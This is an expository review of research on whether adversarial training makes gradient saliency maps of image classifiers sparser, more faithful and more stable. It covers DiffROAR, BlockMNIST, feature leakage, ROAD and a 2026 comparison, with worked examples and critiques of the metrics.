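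Their elastic-net penalty is ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂², which they expected to give sparse maps that vary less between training runs. Its adversary can change each pixel by up to ε₁ without a deduction, but a larger change δ subtracts (|δ| − ε₁)²/(4ε₂) from the adversary's gain. For a pixel with a derivative of 3, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the best change is 0.4. It raises the loss by 1.2, and subtracting 0.45 leaves a net gain of 0.75, which equals the penalty 0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × 9.

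For each penalty there is a formula for the best perturbation, so training needs only one extra gradient per step:

| Penalty on the gradient | Perturbation |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | ε times the sign of each derivative |
| Group norm | the gradient in each patch, rescaled to length ε |
| Elastic net | ε₁ times the sign of each derivative, plus 2ε₂ times the gradient |

The rule for the ℓ1 norm is the familiar single-step attack. Gong and colleagues also tried seven steps. The maps looked about as good, but they were less sparse with the ℓ1 penalty and sparser with the elastic net.

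They tested the three penalties on ImageNette with EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network. The budgets apply to images rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Besides the Gini index, they reported DiffROAR, which is the accuracy of networks retrained without the lowest-ranked pixels minus the accuracy of networks retrained without the highest-ranked ones. A higher score means the map better identifies pixels with information about the class.

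| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.05 | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Group, ε = 0.10 | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
| Group, ε = 1.00 | 52.70% | 0.40% | 83.80% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.05 | 61.84% | 2.11% | 84.69% |

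As the ℓ1 budget grows, the maps get steadily sparser, but the DiffROAR score peaks at the smallest budget and then falls most of the way back to the standard network's. The group norm with ε = 1 gives a sparser map than the standard network's, but one that is much worse at identifying informative pixels. The scores are averages of 27 measurements and differ by only a few percentage points, so their exact order is uncertain, but they do not support the idea that sparser maps are better. The Gini index is also a poor measure of sparsity under the group norm because it counts pixels rather than patches. It gives the same value to the gradients (3, 4 | 0, 0) and (3, 0 | 4, 0), where the bar separates patches.

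Gong and colleagues found that putting the same penalties directly into the loss failed to produce structured maps, which they take as evidence for adversarial training. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did get edge-like gradients from a direct ℓ1 penalty. They blamed earlier failures on the ReLU, but that is a less likely explanation for Gong and colleagues' result, because EfficientNet normally has a smooth activation function. The strength of the penalty or the details of the optimisation are likelier causes. Adding random noise to the training images produced maps that were less noisy than those from standard training, but clearly worse than those from adversarial training.

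One of their main arguments is that adversarial training makes maps sparse without loss of fidelity, whereas methods that thin out a finished map lose a lot. In their opening example, removing weak pixels from a standard network's map raises its Gini index from 42 to 72 per cent, but the map keeps only 17 per cent of its fidelity. The elastic-net network's map has a Gini index of 70 per cent and a fidelity of 100 per cent. But they define fidelity relative to the plain gradient of the same network, and their map is that gradient, so it scores 100 per cent by definition. The two methods also have different purposes, since thinning out a map is an attempt to explain the original network, while retraining produces a new one. The new network's maps can't be used to explain why a network already in use made a mistake.

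A test with artificial pictures gives more direct evidence. Each of ten classes consists of simple shapes on a dark, blurred or noisy background, and the dataset's designers marked which pixels distinguish the classes and which only show where the object is. When only the distinguishing pixels counted as correct, the standard ResNet-34's maps highlighted 44 per cent of them, and 16 per cent of the pixels highlighted were correct. Adversarial training with the elastic net penalty raised these figures to 66 and 31 per cent, and the other two penalties did nearly as well. When Gong and colleagues counted both kinds of marked pixel as correct, adversarial training with the three penalties lowered both figures, because the maps no longer showed the pixels that only locate the object. The markings record which pixels carry information about the class, and a network could in principle use others,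 but it has few alternatives in such simple pictures.

They also ran the two randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. With random weights, the maps were blank. With random labels, adversarial training produced a network that gave every image the same output, so its gradient was zero everywhere. In the original test, by contrast, the network memorised the random labels. This result shows that the maps depend on training, but not how they would look for a robust network that had learned something false.

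Finally, Gong and colleagues used the method to bring the maps closer to where people look. Their dataset, CUB-GHA, pairs photographs of 200 bird species with records of where bird experts looked while identifying them. The gradient penalty is a weighted squared ℓ2 norm, with large weights where the experts did not look. In practice, the researchers also made the weights negative where the experts looked most. The perturbation at those pixels lowers the loss instead of raising it, which encourages the network to use them. The derivation requires positive weights, so it does not cover this case.

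The table compares this with plain ℓ2 adversarial training. It gives the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map.

| Strength ε | Gaze-weighted training | Accuracy, gaze-weighted | Plain ℓ2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.42% | 67.58% | 33.42% |
| 0.1 | 35.07% | 67.50% | 32.92% |
| 0.5 | 38.74% | 66.56% | 33.52% |
| 1.0 | 42.63% | 66.65% | 34.22% |
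| 5.0 | 50.62% | 64.99% | 31.83% |

Gaze-weighted training moved the maps from the whole body of the bird towards parts such as the head, and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. It is less certain that the network's decisions shifted too, because Gong and colleagues did not cover the head and measure the effect. They conclude that networks and bird experts can rely on different features of a complex picture. Plain ℓ2 training did little to reduce this difference, leaving the overlap almost unchanged at every strength.

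## Whether gradients mark the features that decide the class: DiffROAR and BlockMNIST, 2021

Anyone who reads a gradient as a saliency map assumes that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. By 2021 the evidence for this in standard networks conflicted. Raw gradients had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but they ranked pixels no better than chance in Hooker and colleagues' original remove-and-retrain experiments. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption on standard and robust networks, first with ordinary image collections and then with artificial images they built so that they knew which part decided the class.

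### Keeping only the top or the bottom of the ranking

For the ordinary images they devised DiffROAR, the variant of remove-and-retrain that Gong and colleagues later used. It has five steps:

1. Train a network and compute, for every image, the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Rank each image's pixel values by the absolute size of their derivatives.
3. Make two altered copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k per cent of each image's values, the other only the bottom k per cent. All other values become zero.
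4. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
5. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom k per cent from the accuracy for the top k per cent.

Suppose k is 20, and the new network is 70 per cent accurate with the top fifth of the values and 55 per cent accurate with the bottom fifth. DiffROAR is then +15 percentage points. If the accuracies were swapped, it would be −15, and the pixels ranked as unimportant would carry more information about the class than those ranked as important. A random ranking scores zero on average. Every ranking scores zero at k = 100, because both copies are then the full dataset.

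When the same number of pixels is kept, DiffROAR equals the sum of the ROAR and KAR scores that Kim and colleagues used, because the accuracy with randomly kept pixels cancels out.

Shah and colleagues tested k = 5, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, and averaged five runs for each value. They trained the robust networks with eight-step projected gradient descent. For comparison, they scored random rankings and the gradients of linear models.

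### Results on four datasets

The fully connected networks in the table have two hidden layers, and each of their units takes input from every unit in the layer before. ImageNet-10 is a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. Shah and colleagues used these budgets:

| Dataset | Network | ℓ2 budgets | ℓ∞ budgets | DiffROAR of the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | fully connected | 0.1, 0.25 | 1/255, 2/255 | positive at every k below 100% |
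| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 0.5, 1 | 4/255, 16/255 | no better than random at most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.25, 0.5 | 8/255 | negative at k below about 40% |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | 1 | 2/255, 4/255 | negative at k below about 40% |

The assumption therefore held for the standard network on SVHN and failed for the other three. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the pixels with the largest derivatives were less useful to a new network than those with the smallest. The robust networks did much better, scoring roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network on SVHN with k = 10. With k = 5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the top-ranked pixels gave an accuracy about 40 points higher than the bottom-ranked ones. The gaps were smaller on photographs, where the plot axes run from −10 to 20 points for ImageNet-10 and from −5 to 25 for CIFAR-10.

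Three other convolutional architectures gave a similar contrast. At k = 20, the standard DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11 scored about −5, 2 and 1, while the versions adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 each scored about 15. Standard networks therefore don't always score below zero, though none of these three scored well. The pattern on CIFAR-10 also held under changes to the learning rate, momentum and weight decay used in retraining, and when the missing pixels were filled with random noise instead of zeros.

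Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues observed that the gradient of their standard Swin network tended to be larger in flat regions than on edges, which may help explain the negative scores. If the ResNets behaved the same way, keeping their top-ranked pixels would preserve flat regions and remove much of the outline.

Shah and colleagues also report that a larger budget raised the score at every k on all four datasets. The evidence for this is weaker than for the difference between standard and robust networks, because the main comparison has at most two budgets per norm on each dataset. Gong and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNette, where the score was highest at the smallest of three ℓ∞ budgets. They used a different architecture and mostly single-step attacks, and all their scores were within a few points of each other, so the two results may not really conflict, but it remains unclear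 whether more robustness always gives a better ranking.

### A digit and a patch

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network relies on when it classifies real photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, whose pictures consist of two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other always contains the same kind of square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, which carries no information about the label. The digit is placed at random, on top in half the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

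Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. Blacking out the patch left almost every prediction unchanged, so a map of what decides the class should highlight only the digit. The gradients of a standard ResNet-18 and a standard fully connected network highlighted both the digit and the patch. The gradients of a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2, and of a fully connected network trained with a budget of 4, highlighted only the digit.

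Beyond the example pictures, Shah and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked pixels that fell in the patch's block, averaged over the whole test set. It was much larger for the standard networks than for the robust ones. They saw the same contrast with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits. They also ruled out the network's random starting weights as the source of the stray highlights, because after training the derivatives were at least ten times as large as before and uncorrelated with their starting values.

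### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images. A linear model gives the simplest example. Suppose each image has ten pixels, where one of the first five equals the class label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five pixels then classifies every image correctly. Because this model is linear, its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for every image. The gradient correctly leaves out the five pixels that never matter, but it can't show which of the first five holds the signal in a particular image.

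A deep network's gradient can vary from image to image, so it does not have to leak into the null patch, the block without a digit. But a BlockMNIST digit can appear in either the top or the bottom block, so the network has to recognise digits in both. If it does this by adding the outputs of a top detector and a bottom detector, the detector covering the null patch still has a gradient there, which shows how to make the patch more like a 0 or a 1.

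If this account is right, the leak should disappear when the digit never moves. Shah and colleagues trained standard networks on pictures with the digit always on top, and the networks' gradients highlighted the digit and left the patch dark. These networks did not learn to recognise digits everywhere, even though convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position. When the digit was at the bottom instead, their accuracy fell from 100 to about 55 per cent, close to guessing.

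Whether leakage makes a gradient unfaithful depends on what the map is for. In the ten-pixel example, changing any of the first five pixels would change the score, so the gradient is correct in that sense. It shows where a change would matter, not where the evidence in the image lies. Shah and colleagues agree that this seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people usually want a saliency map to show what decided the prediction for a particular image. Someone who reads the map that way would wrongly conclude that the patch was important.

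Multiplying the gradient by the image solves the problem in the ten-pixel example because every pixel except the signal is zero. It does not help in BlockMNIST, where the lines of the patch have nonzero pixel values. Integrated gradients, which include this multiplication, highlighted both blocks in standard networks, as did SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (which divides a score as it passes it back through the network).

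Occlusion covers part of an image and measures how much the output changes. The patch is irrelevant to the correct answer by design, but the occlusion highlights on it suggest that it does affect a standard network's score, even if it rarely changes the label.

### What the theorem proves

Shah and colleagues' theorem covers a more general version of the ten-pixel data. An image consists of d blocks. One of the first d/2, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class, and every block also contains a little noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width. Chizat and Bach had shown that if gradient descent converges in this setting, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin. The margin is the smallest score in favour of the correct class on any image, for a fixed overall size of the weights.

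Shah and colleagues prove that, if the noise is small enough, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same nonzero length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. The gradient separates blocks that can contain the signal from blocks that never do, but it does not show which block contains the signal in a given image.

Their proof constructs this classifier explicitly. For the ten-pixel data, let s be the sum of the first five pixels. Apart from a constant factor, the network computes

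ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(1 − s)

For s between −1 and 1 this is 2s, so the network behaves like the linear model on all the data, although it could compute a more complicated function. One pair of hidden units handles all five positions, which gives a larger margin than dividing the same total weight among five pairs.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists but only assumes that gradient descent converges to it. An experiment with the ten-pixel data supports this assumption. A standard network with 10,000 hidden units gave equal weight to all five positions, as predicted. The same network, trained adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, marked only the pixel with the signal.

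The sum of the five pixels cannot survive such an attack. An adversary who subtracts 0.35 from each pixel lowers it from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. For the robust case, Shah and colleagues conjecture that with a budget close to 0.5, the maximum-margin network has a separate pair of units for each position and adds up

ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)

over the first five pixels. A pixel contributes only if its absolute value is above 1/3. The pairs at the empty positions are switched off, so their derivatives are zero and the gradient marks only the signal. Shah and colleagues prove this last step, but not that adversarial training leads to this network. As evidence, they report that in a trained network the units tied to a single pixel had the most influence on the output, and that most units had a negative constant term, as in the formula.

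The conjecture can't be right exactly as stated. With a budget of 0.35, the network in the formula withstands the attack. The signal falls to 0.65 and contributes 0.95, while the other four pixels, at −0.35, contribute −0.05 each, for a total of 0.75. But with a budget of 0.45, the signal contributes 0.65 and the other four −0.35 each, so the total is −0.75 and the answer is wrong. Using ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−2xᵢ − 1) instead raises the threshold to 1/2, which makes the total 0.1 and the answer correct. This alternative has the same kind of gradient, so the idea behind the conjecture may well still hold. For now, though, the evidence that robust training stops the leak is experimental.

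Leakage also does not explain the negative DiffROAR scores. In the ten-pixel data, a leaking gradient still ranks the five possible signal positions above the five useless ones. At k = 50, the top half always contains the signal and the bottom half never does, so new networks would be 100 per cent accurate when trained on the top half and 50 per cent when trained on the bottom. At k = 10, the top-ranked pixel is the signal a fifth of the time, so accuracy would be 60 per cent with that pixel and 50 per cent with the bottom-ranked one. Leakage can bring the score close to zero, but something else must have made it negative on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

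### A later measurement of the leak

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, measured the leak on BlockMNIST. Their measure was the average Euclidean length of the integrated gradients in the patch's block, which would ideally be zero. They compared several kinds of training, including their new penalty on the gradient of log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the zⱼ are the logits.

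| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under a 20-step ℓ∞ attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 0.00% | 99.12% |
| Adversarial, single-step | 3.324 | 0.00% | 99.02% |
| Adversarial, projected gradient descent | 2.313 | 28.05% | 98.97% |
| Gradient penalty | 3.461 | 21.14% | 94.56% |
| Penalty of Yang and colleagues | 2.259 | 29.36% | 93.05% |

Multi-step adversarial training reduced the leak by a little over a third, less than the clean pictures of Shah and colleagues suggest. The gradient penalty made the network considerably more robust but hardly reduced the leak, and Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness is not enough to suppress it. If they are right, the dark patch is not due to smaller gradients, which both kinds of training produce and which make them look alike in other experiments.

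The score has two weaknesses. First, it isn't divided by the attributions in the digit's block, so a network with smaller logits overall gets a lower score even if it highlights the patch just as much relative to the digit. Second, integrated gradients average over a path from a black picture to the real one, while the gradient penalty acts only at the training pictures. The penalised network may therefore leak along the path but not at the real picture, which is the only point a plain saliency map uses.

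### Whether retraining tests the original network

Like the tests of Kim and colleagues, DiffROAR assumes that retrained networks use the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues name this as its main limitation, and cite studies in which networks of the same architecture learned similar features. They also note that if every pixel is positive in one class and negative in the other, the test is useless, because any pixel is enough to identify the class and all rankings score the same. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, object more generally that retraining judges a map by a different network from the one it is supposed to explain. Using their own test, which needs no retraining, they found that robust networks may produce more plausible maps without being more explainable. However, their robust networks used noise training or a Bayesian design rather than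 adversarial training.

The objection matters most for the negative scores. A standard network may depend on faint patterns spread over many pixels, and masking destroys these more thoroughly than it does a large patch of colour. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, averaging 1,000 of the weak features instead of all 10,000 lowers accuracy from 99.87 to about 83 per cent. The top-ranked pixels could therefore matter to the original network but be of little use to a new one given only a tenth of the picture.

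Conversely, a ranking can score well because it suits the images, regardless of which network produced it. In a deletion test without retraining, Srinivas and Fleuret found that gradients from a network trained with a gradient penalty were better than a standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels the standard network could do without. Likewise, a high DiffROAR score for a robust network shows that its gradient finds informative pixels. This would be expected if the network uses those pixels, but it is not direct evidence that it does.

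As in the tests of Kim and colleagues, the positions of the missing pixels can also reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show which pixels a map selected but not their colours. With masks from variants of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full pictures. DiffROAR is the difference between two accuracies, and such a leak raises both. At k = 50 the two masks are exact complements and reveal the same shape, so much of the effect should cancel. It may not cancel at k = 10, because the top tenth of a robust network's ranking might trace the object while the bottom tenth is scattered over the background. Some of the robust networks' advantage could then come from the outline of the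 mask.

Replacing zeros with random noise, as Shah and colleagues did, does not remove this problem, because a network can recognise noise too. Rong and colleagues instead fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed filling value and 0.61 with the new filling. Repeating DiffROAR on robust networks with this filling would show how much of their advantage depends on the mask.

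Smoothness also biases remove-and-retrain scores, and adversarial training makes gradients smoother. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs without using any map. Retrained networks were 71 per cent accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered, but 28 per cent accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. Blurring the maps of various attribution methods on three datasets improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, so a better score is not in itself evidence of a more faithful map.

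This is a serious problem for the ROAR scores of Kim and colleagues, who compared gradients with scattered random pixels, but less of a problem for DiffROAR. A smooth map leaves solid patches whether DiffROAR keeps the top pixels or the bottom ones, so both accuracies fall. A smooth random map whose high and low regions look alike would beat scattered pixels under ROAR but score zero on average under DiffROAR.

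Despite these problems, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts retraining among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because the retrained networks can adapt to blanked-out pixels. Retraining takes so much computation that researchers have mostly used it in small experiments.

These objections don't apply to BlockMNIST, which needs no retraining. Its weakness is that in real photographs an object can be anywhere, not just in one of two places, and the background is often informative about the class. A robust network that ignores a patch of lines might still use such a background, and BlockMNIST can't show whether the network's gradient would then highlight it. The artificial pictures of Gong and colleagues are more varied. Adversarial training also increased the share of highlighted pixels that distinguish the classes in those pictures, but only to about a third.

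### Logit gradients and loss gradients

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient of a logit, so their results are open to Srinivas and Fleuret's objection that adding the same function to every logit changes the logit gradients but not the predictions. In principle, a standard network could score low on DiffROAR only because its logits share an irrelevant function, and adversarial training might simply remove that function.

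The loss gradient is immune to this. If the correct class is i, it equals

∇L = −∇zᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

where zⱼ is the logit and pⱼ the probability of class j. A function g(x) shared by all the logits adds −∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, exactly ∇g to the second, so it drops out.

Shah and colleagues repeated DiffROAR with loss gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. The standard ResNets again scored below zero, this time when k was below about 30 per cent, and the robust ResNets scored above zero at every k below 100 per cent. A shared function therefore cannot explain the difference between the standard and robust models.

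The check does not cover the BlockMNIST maps or the leakage score of Yang and colleagues. Both are computed from logits, so some of the highlighting on the patch could come from a function that all the logits share. The theorem partly addresses this concern because it establishes leakage for the loss gradient.

Loss gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient completely. A ripple of 0.001 · sin(10,000x) in one pixel value x changes the loss by at most 0.001, but changes the derivative by up to 10. A robust model could in principle have such a ripple, since an adversary could use it to raise the loss by at most 0.002. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that when a network is very confident and correct, the loss gradient is close to zero, so small irregularities left by training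 can dominate it.

Real networks can learn misleading gradients without losing accuracy. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes an experiment in which an extra training term pushed networks' gradients towards an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner of every picture. The networks were as accurate as those with ordinary training, but their gradient maps gave no useful information about the digits, even with SmoothGrad. Networks are trained this way only to demonstrate the problem, and those of Shah and colleagues had no such term. Still, the result shows that a classifier's accuracy is no assurance that its gradient map is right.

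## Stability, faithfulness and human ratings: a 2026 comparison

Gong and colleagues found in 2024 that a sparser gradient map does not necessarily rank pixels better. In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity, stability and faithfulness on one set of networks and asked people to rate the maps.

### Three versions of each network

For each of three datasets, the 2026 comparison included a standard network, a robust one, and a robust one with an extra block that smooths its internal features. The networks trained on Fashion-MNIST were small convolutional networks, those trained on CIFAR-10 were wide residual networks, and those trained on ImageNette were ResNet-18s. The ℓ∞ perturbation budget was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for ImageNette.

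| Test images | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attacked | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette, unaltered | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, attacked | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

The robust ImageNette network is a poor example of a robust classifier. It lost 25.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and still classified only 12.2 per cent of the attacked images correctly. Gong and colleagues' network kept an accuracy of 84.1 per cent on ImageNette with a perturbation budget of roughly 3/255, so adversarial training need not reduce accuracy this much.

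Bhusal and colleagues do not give the budget of their test attack, which also makes the other figures hard to judge. On CIFAR-10, 54.3 per cent would be a remarkable result against changes of 0.1, because the network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 reached only 47.4 per cent against changes a third as large.

The smoothing block comes after the first convolutional or residual block, which outputs a stack of small images called channels. It blurs each channel with a 3 × 3 filter, mixes the blurred channels using learned weights, and adds the result to the original channels. This keeps fine detail but makes it weaker relative to smooth patterns. For example, if the learned weights copied each blurred channel unchanged, a smooth pattern would double in strength, while a pattern that blurring removes would stay the same.

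### The curvature argument

Bhusal and colleagues motivate the smoothing with a calculation for a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where w holds the weights and H is a smooth activation function. The gradient of this network is H′(w·x) times w. Moving the image from x to x′ changes w·x by at most ‖w‖‖x′ − x‖, and the slope H′ then changes by at most that amount times the greatest curvature of H. So

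‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

With weights (3, 4), a maximum curvature of 0.25 and a step of length 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.25 × 25 × 0.1 = 0.625. The bound for integrated gradients has an extra term for the slope of H, and its curvature term grows with the distance between the image and the baseline. By this analysis, training that reduces the curvature or the size of the weights should make maps more stable.

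The gradient of a single layer is always a multiple of w, so changing the image can make the whole map brighter or dimmer but can't change its pattern. After rescaling for display, the map would look the same for every image. A deep network's map is unstable because the pattern itself changes, so the single-layer argument leaves out most of what needs explaining. The bound also requires a smooth activation, and ResNets normally use ReLUs, which are not smooth. The argument is a reasonable motivation for trying smoothing, but it does not predict the results below.

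### Stable under noise, unstable relative to the output

To measure how stable saliency maps are under small input changes, Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to an image, kept the noisy copy if the predicted class stayed the same, and compared the two maps by structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch, and equals 1 if they are identical. As the noise grew, the standard networks' maps changed fastest. The robust networks' maps were more stable, and smoothing improved their stability further, most clearly on ImageNette. Part of the advantage may come from sparsity, because SSIM counts two black patches as a perfect match.

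The output-side measure gave the opposite result. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, had objected to judging a map only by how much it changes when the input changes. Two inputs can be almost identical and get the same label while the model processes them quite differently, and then a faithful explanation ought to differ as well. They proposed several measures that take the model's behaviour into account. One of them, relative output stability (ROS), compares the change in the map φ with the change in the logits z:

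ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c)

Here x′ ranges over slightly altered copies of x with the same predicted class. The division by φ(x) is done separately for each pixel, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map. Agarwal and colleagues tested the measure on tables of credit, bail and income records, not on images, and used it to compare explanation methods for a given model. Bhusal and colleagues used it to compare models:

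| Map and dataset | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Plain gradient, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Plain gradient, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Integrated gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

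Adversarial training raised instability in all six rows. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index of the plain gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.68, while its output instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Bhusal and colleagues call this a trade-off between sparsity and stability. Smoothing lowered instability in every row, though barely for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, and kept the Gini index within 0.01 of the robust network's.

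The formula may produce much of this trade-off by itself, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and robust training keeps the logits steady. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 60 per cent and its logits by 0.3, which gives a ratio of 2. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 40 per cent and its logits by 0.16, the ratio is 2.5, so the robust network gets the worse score although its map is steadier. Halving every logit also doubles the ratio, although it changes neither the predicted class nor the displayed map.

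Sparsity has a similar effect on the numerator. A pixel whose value rises from 0.01 to 0.03 has a relative change of 200 per cent, while one that rises from 0.5 to 0.6 has a relative change of only 20 per cent, even though its absolute change is five times as large. A sparse map has many tiny values, so it tends to score badly for changes that nobody would see. The measure is still useful, because a map that changes while the output stays the same is hard to interpret. But it is better suited to comparing methods on one network than to comparing networks that differ in both sparsity and logit size.

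The differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette are also small, and an experiment with other filters suggests how much of them could be due to chance. Bhusal and colleagues repeated the smoothing with a mean filter, which gives each of the nine values in a 3 × 3 window the same weight, 0.111. Their Gaussian filter is nearly identical. By their formula, its standard deviation for a 32-pixel image is 5.15 pixels, so its weights range only from 0.110 to 0.114. Yet the ImageNette networks with these two filters scored 2.77 and 2.52 with the plain gradient, a larger gap than the one between the standard and robust networks. Bhusal and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The increase for the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST, from 11.03 to 13.12, is the hardest to attribute to chance.

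### Removing pixels without retraining

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues developed from their work on leaking masks. ROAD removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, fills the gaps with noisy averages of the neighbouring pixels and tests the original network on the result. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels together.

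Rong and colleagues argue that the network needs no retraining because the filled pictures look fairly natural. When they removed the most important pixels first in their CIFAR-10 tests, the rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when they filled the gaps with a fixed value instead. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. ROAD also avoids the objection that DiffROAR, by retraining, tests a map on a different network from the one the map is supposed to explain.

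Bhusal and colleagues summarise each test by the average fall in the network's output over the removal steps, so a higher score is better:

| Map and dataset | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Plain gradient, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
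| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, ImageNette | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training made almost no difference to the faithfulness of the plain gradient, even on Fashion-MNIST, where it had made the maps much sparser. It made integrated gradients more faithful on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but not on Fashion-MNIST. Integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient in every column, usually by much more than adversarial training added. On these figures, changing the attribution method is a better way to get a more faithful map than changing the training.

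The largest gain for the plain gradient came from smoothing on ImageNette, which raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19, but this may not mean the maps became more faithful. Song and colleagues found that blurring a finished map, which usually improves its remove-and-retrain score, also improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. The smoothed network's maps are more coherent, so they may benefit in the same way.

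In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) applied nine attribution methods to 12 ImageNet networks and scored the maps by deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image, and a good map should give a small area under the probability curve. Insertion restores pixels to a blank image, and a good map should give a large area. The robust networks always did better on deletion and the standard ones on insertion, because the robust networks were less confident. The standard ResNet-50 gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56, so the robust network's deletion curve started lower and had less area under it whatever the map looked like. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare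 networks that differ in confidence.

Bhusal and colleagues' score measures how far the output falls. If the output is a probability, this would reverse the bias, because a network that starts at 0.56 cannot fall as far as one that starts at 0.89. The noise in the filled pixels could lower a standard network's output whichever pixels it replaces. Bhusal and colleagues don't report a score for randomly chosen pixels; subtracting one, as Kim and colleagues did in their retraining tests, would correct for some of this.

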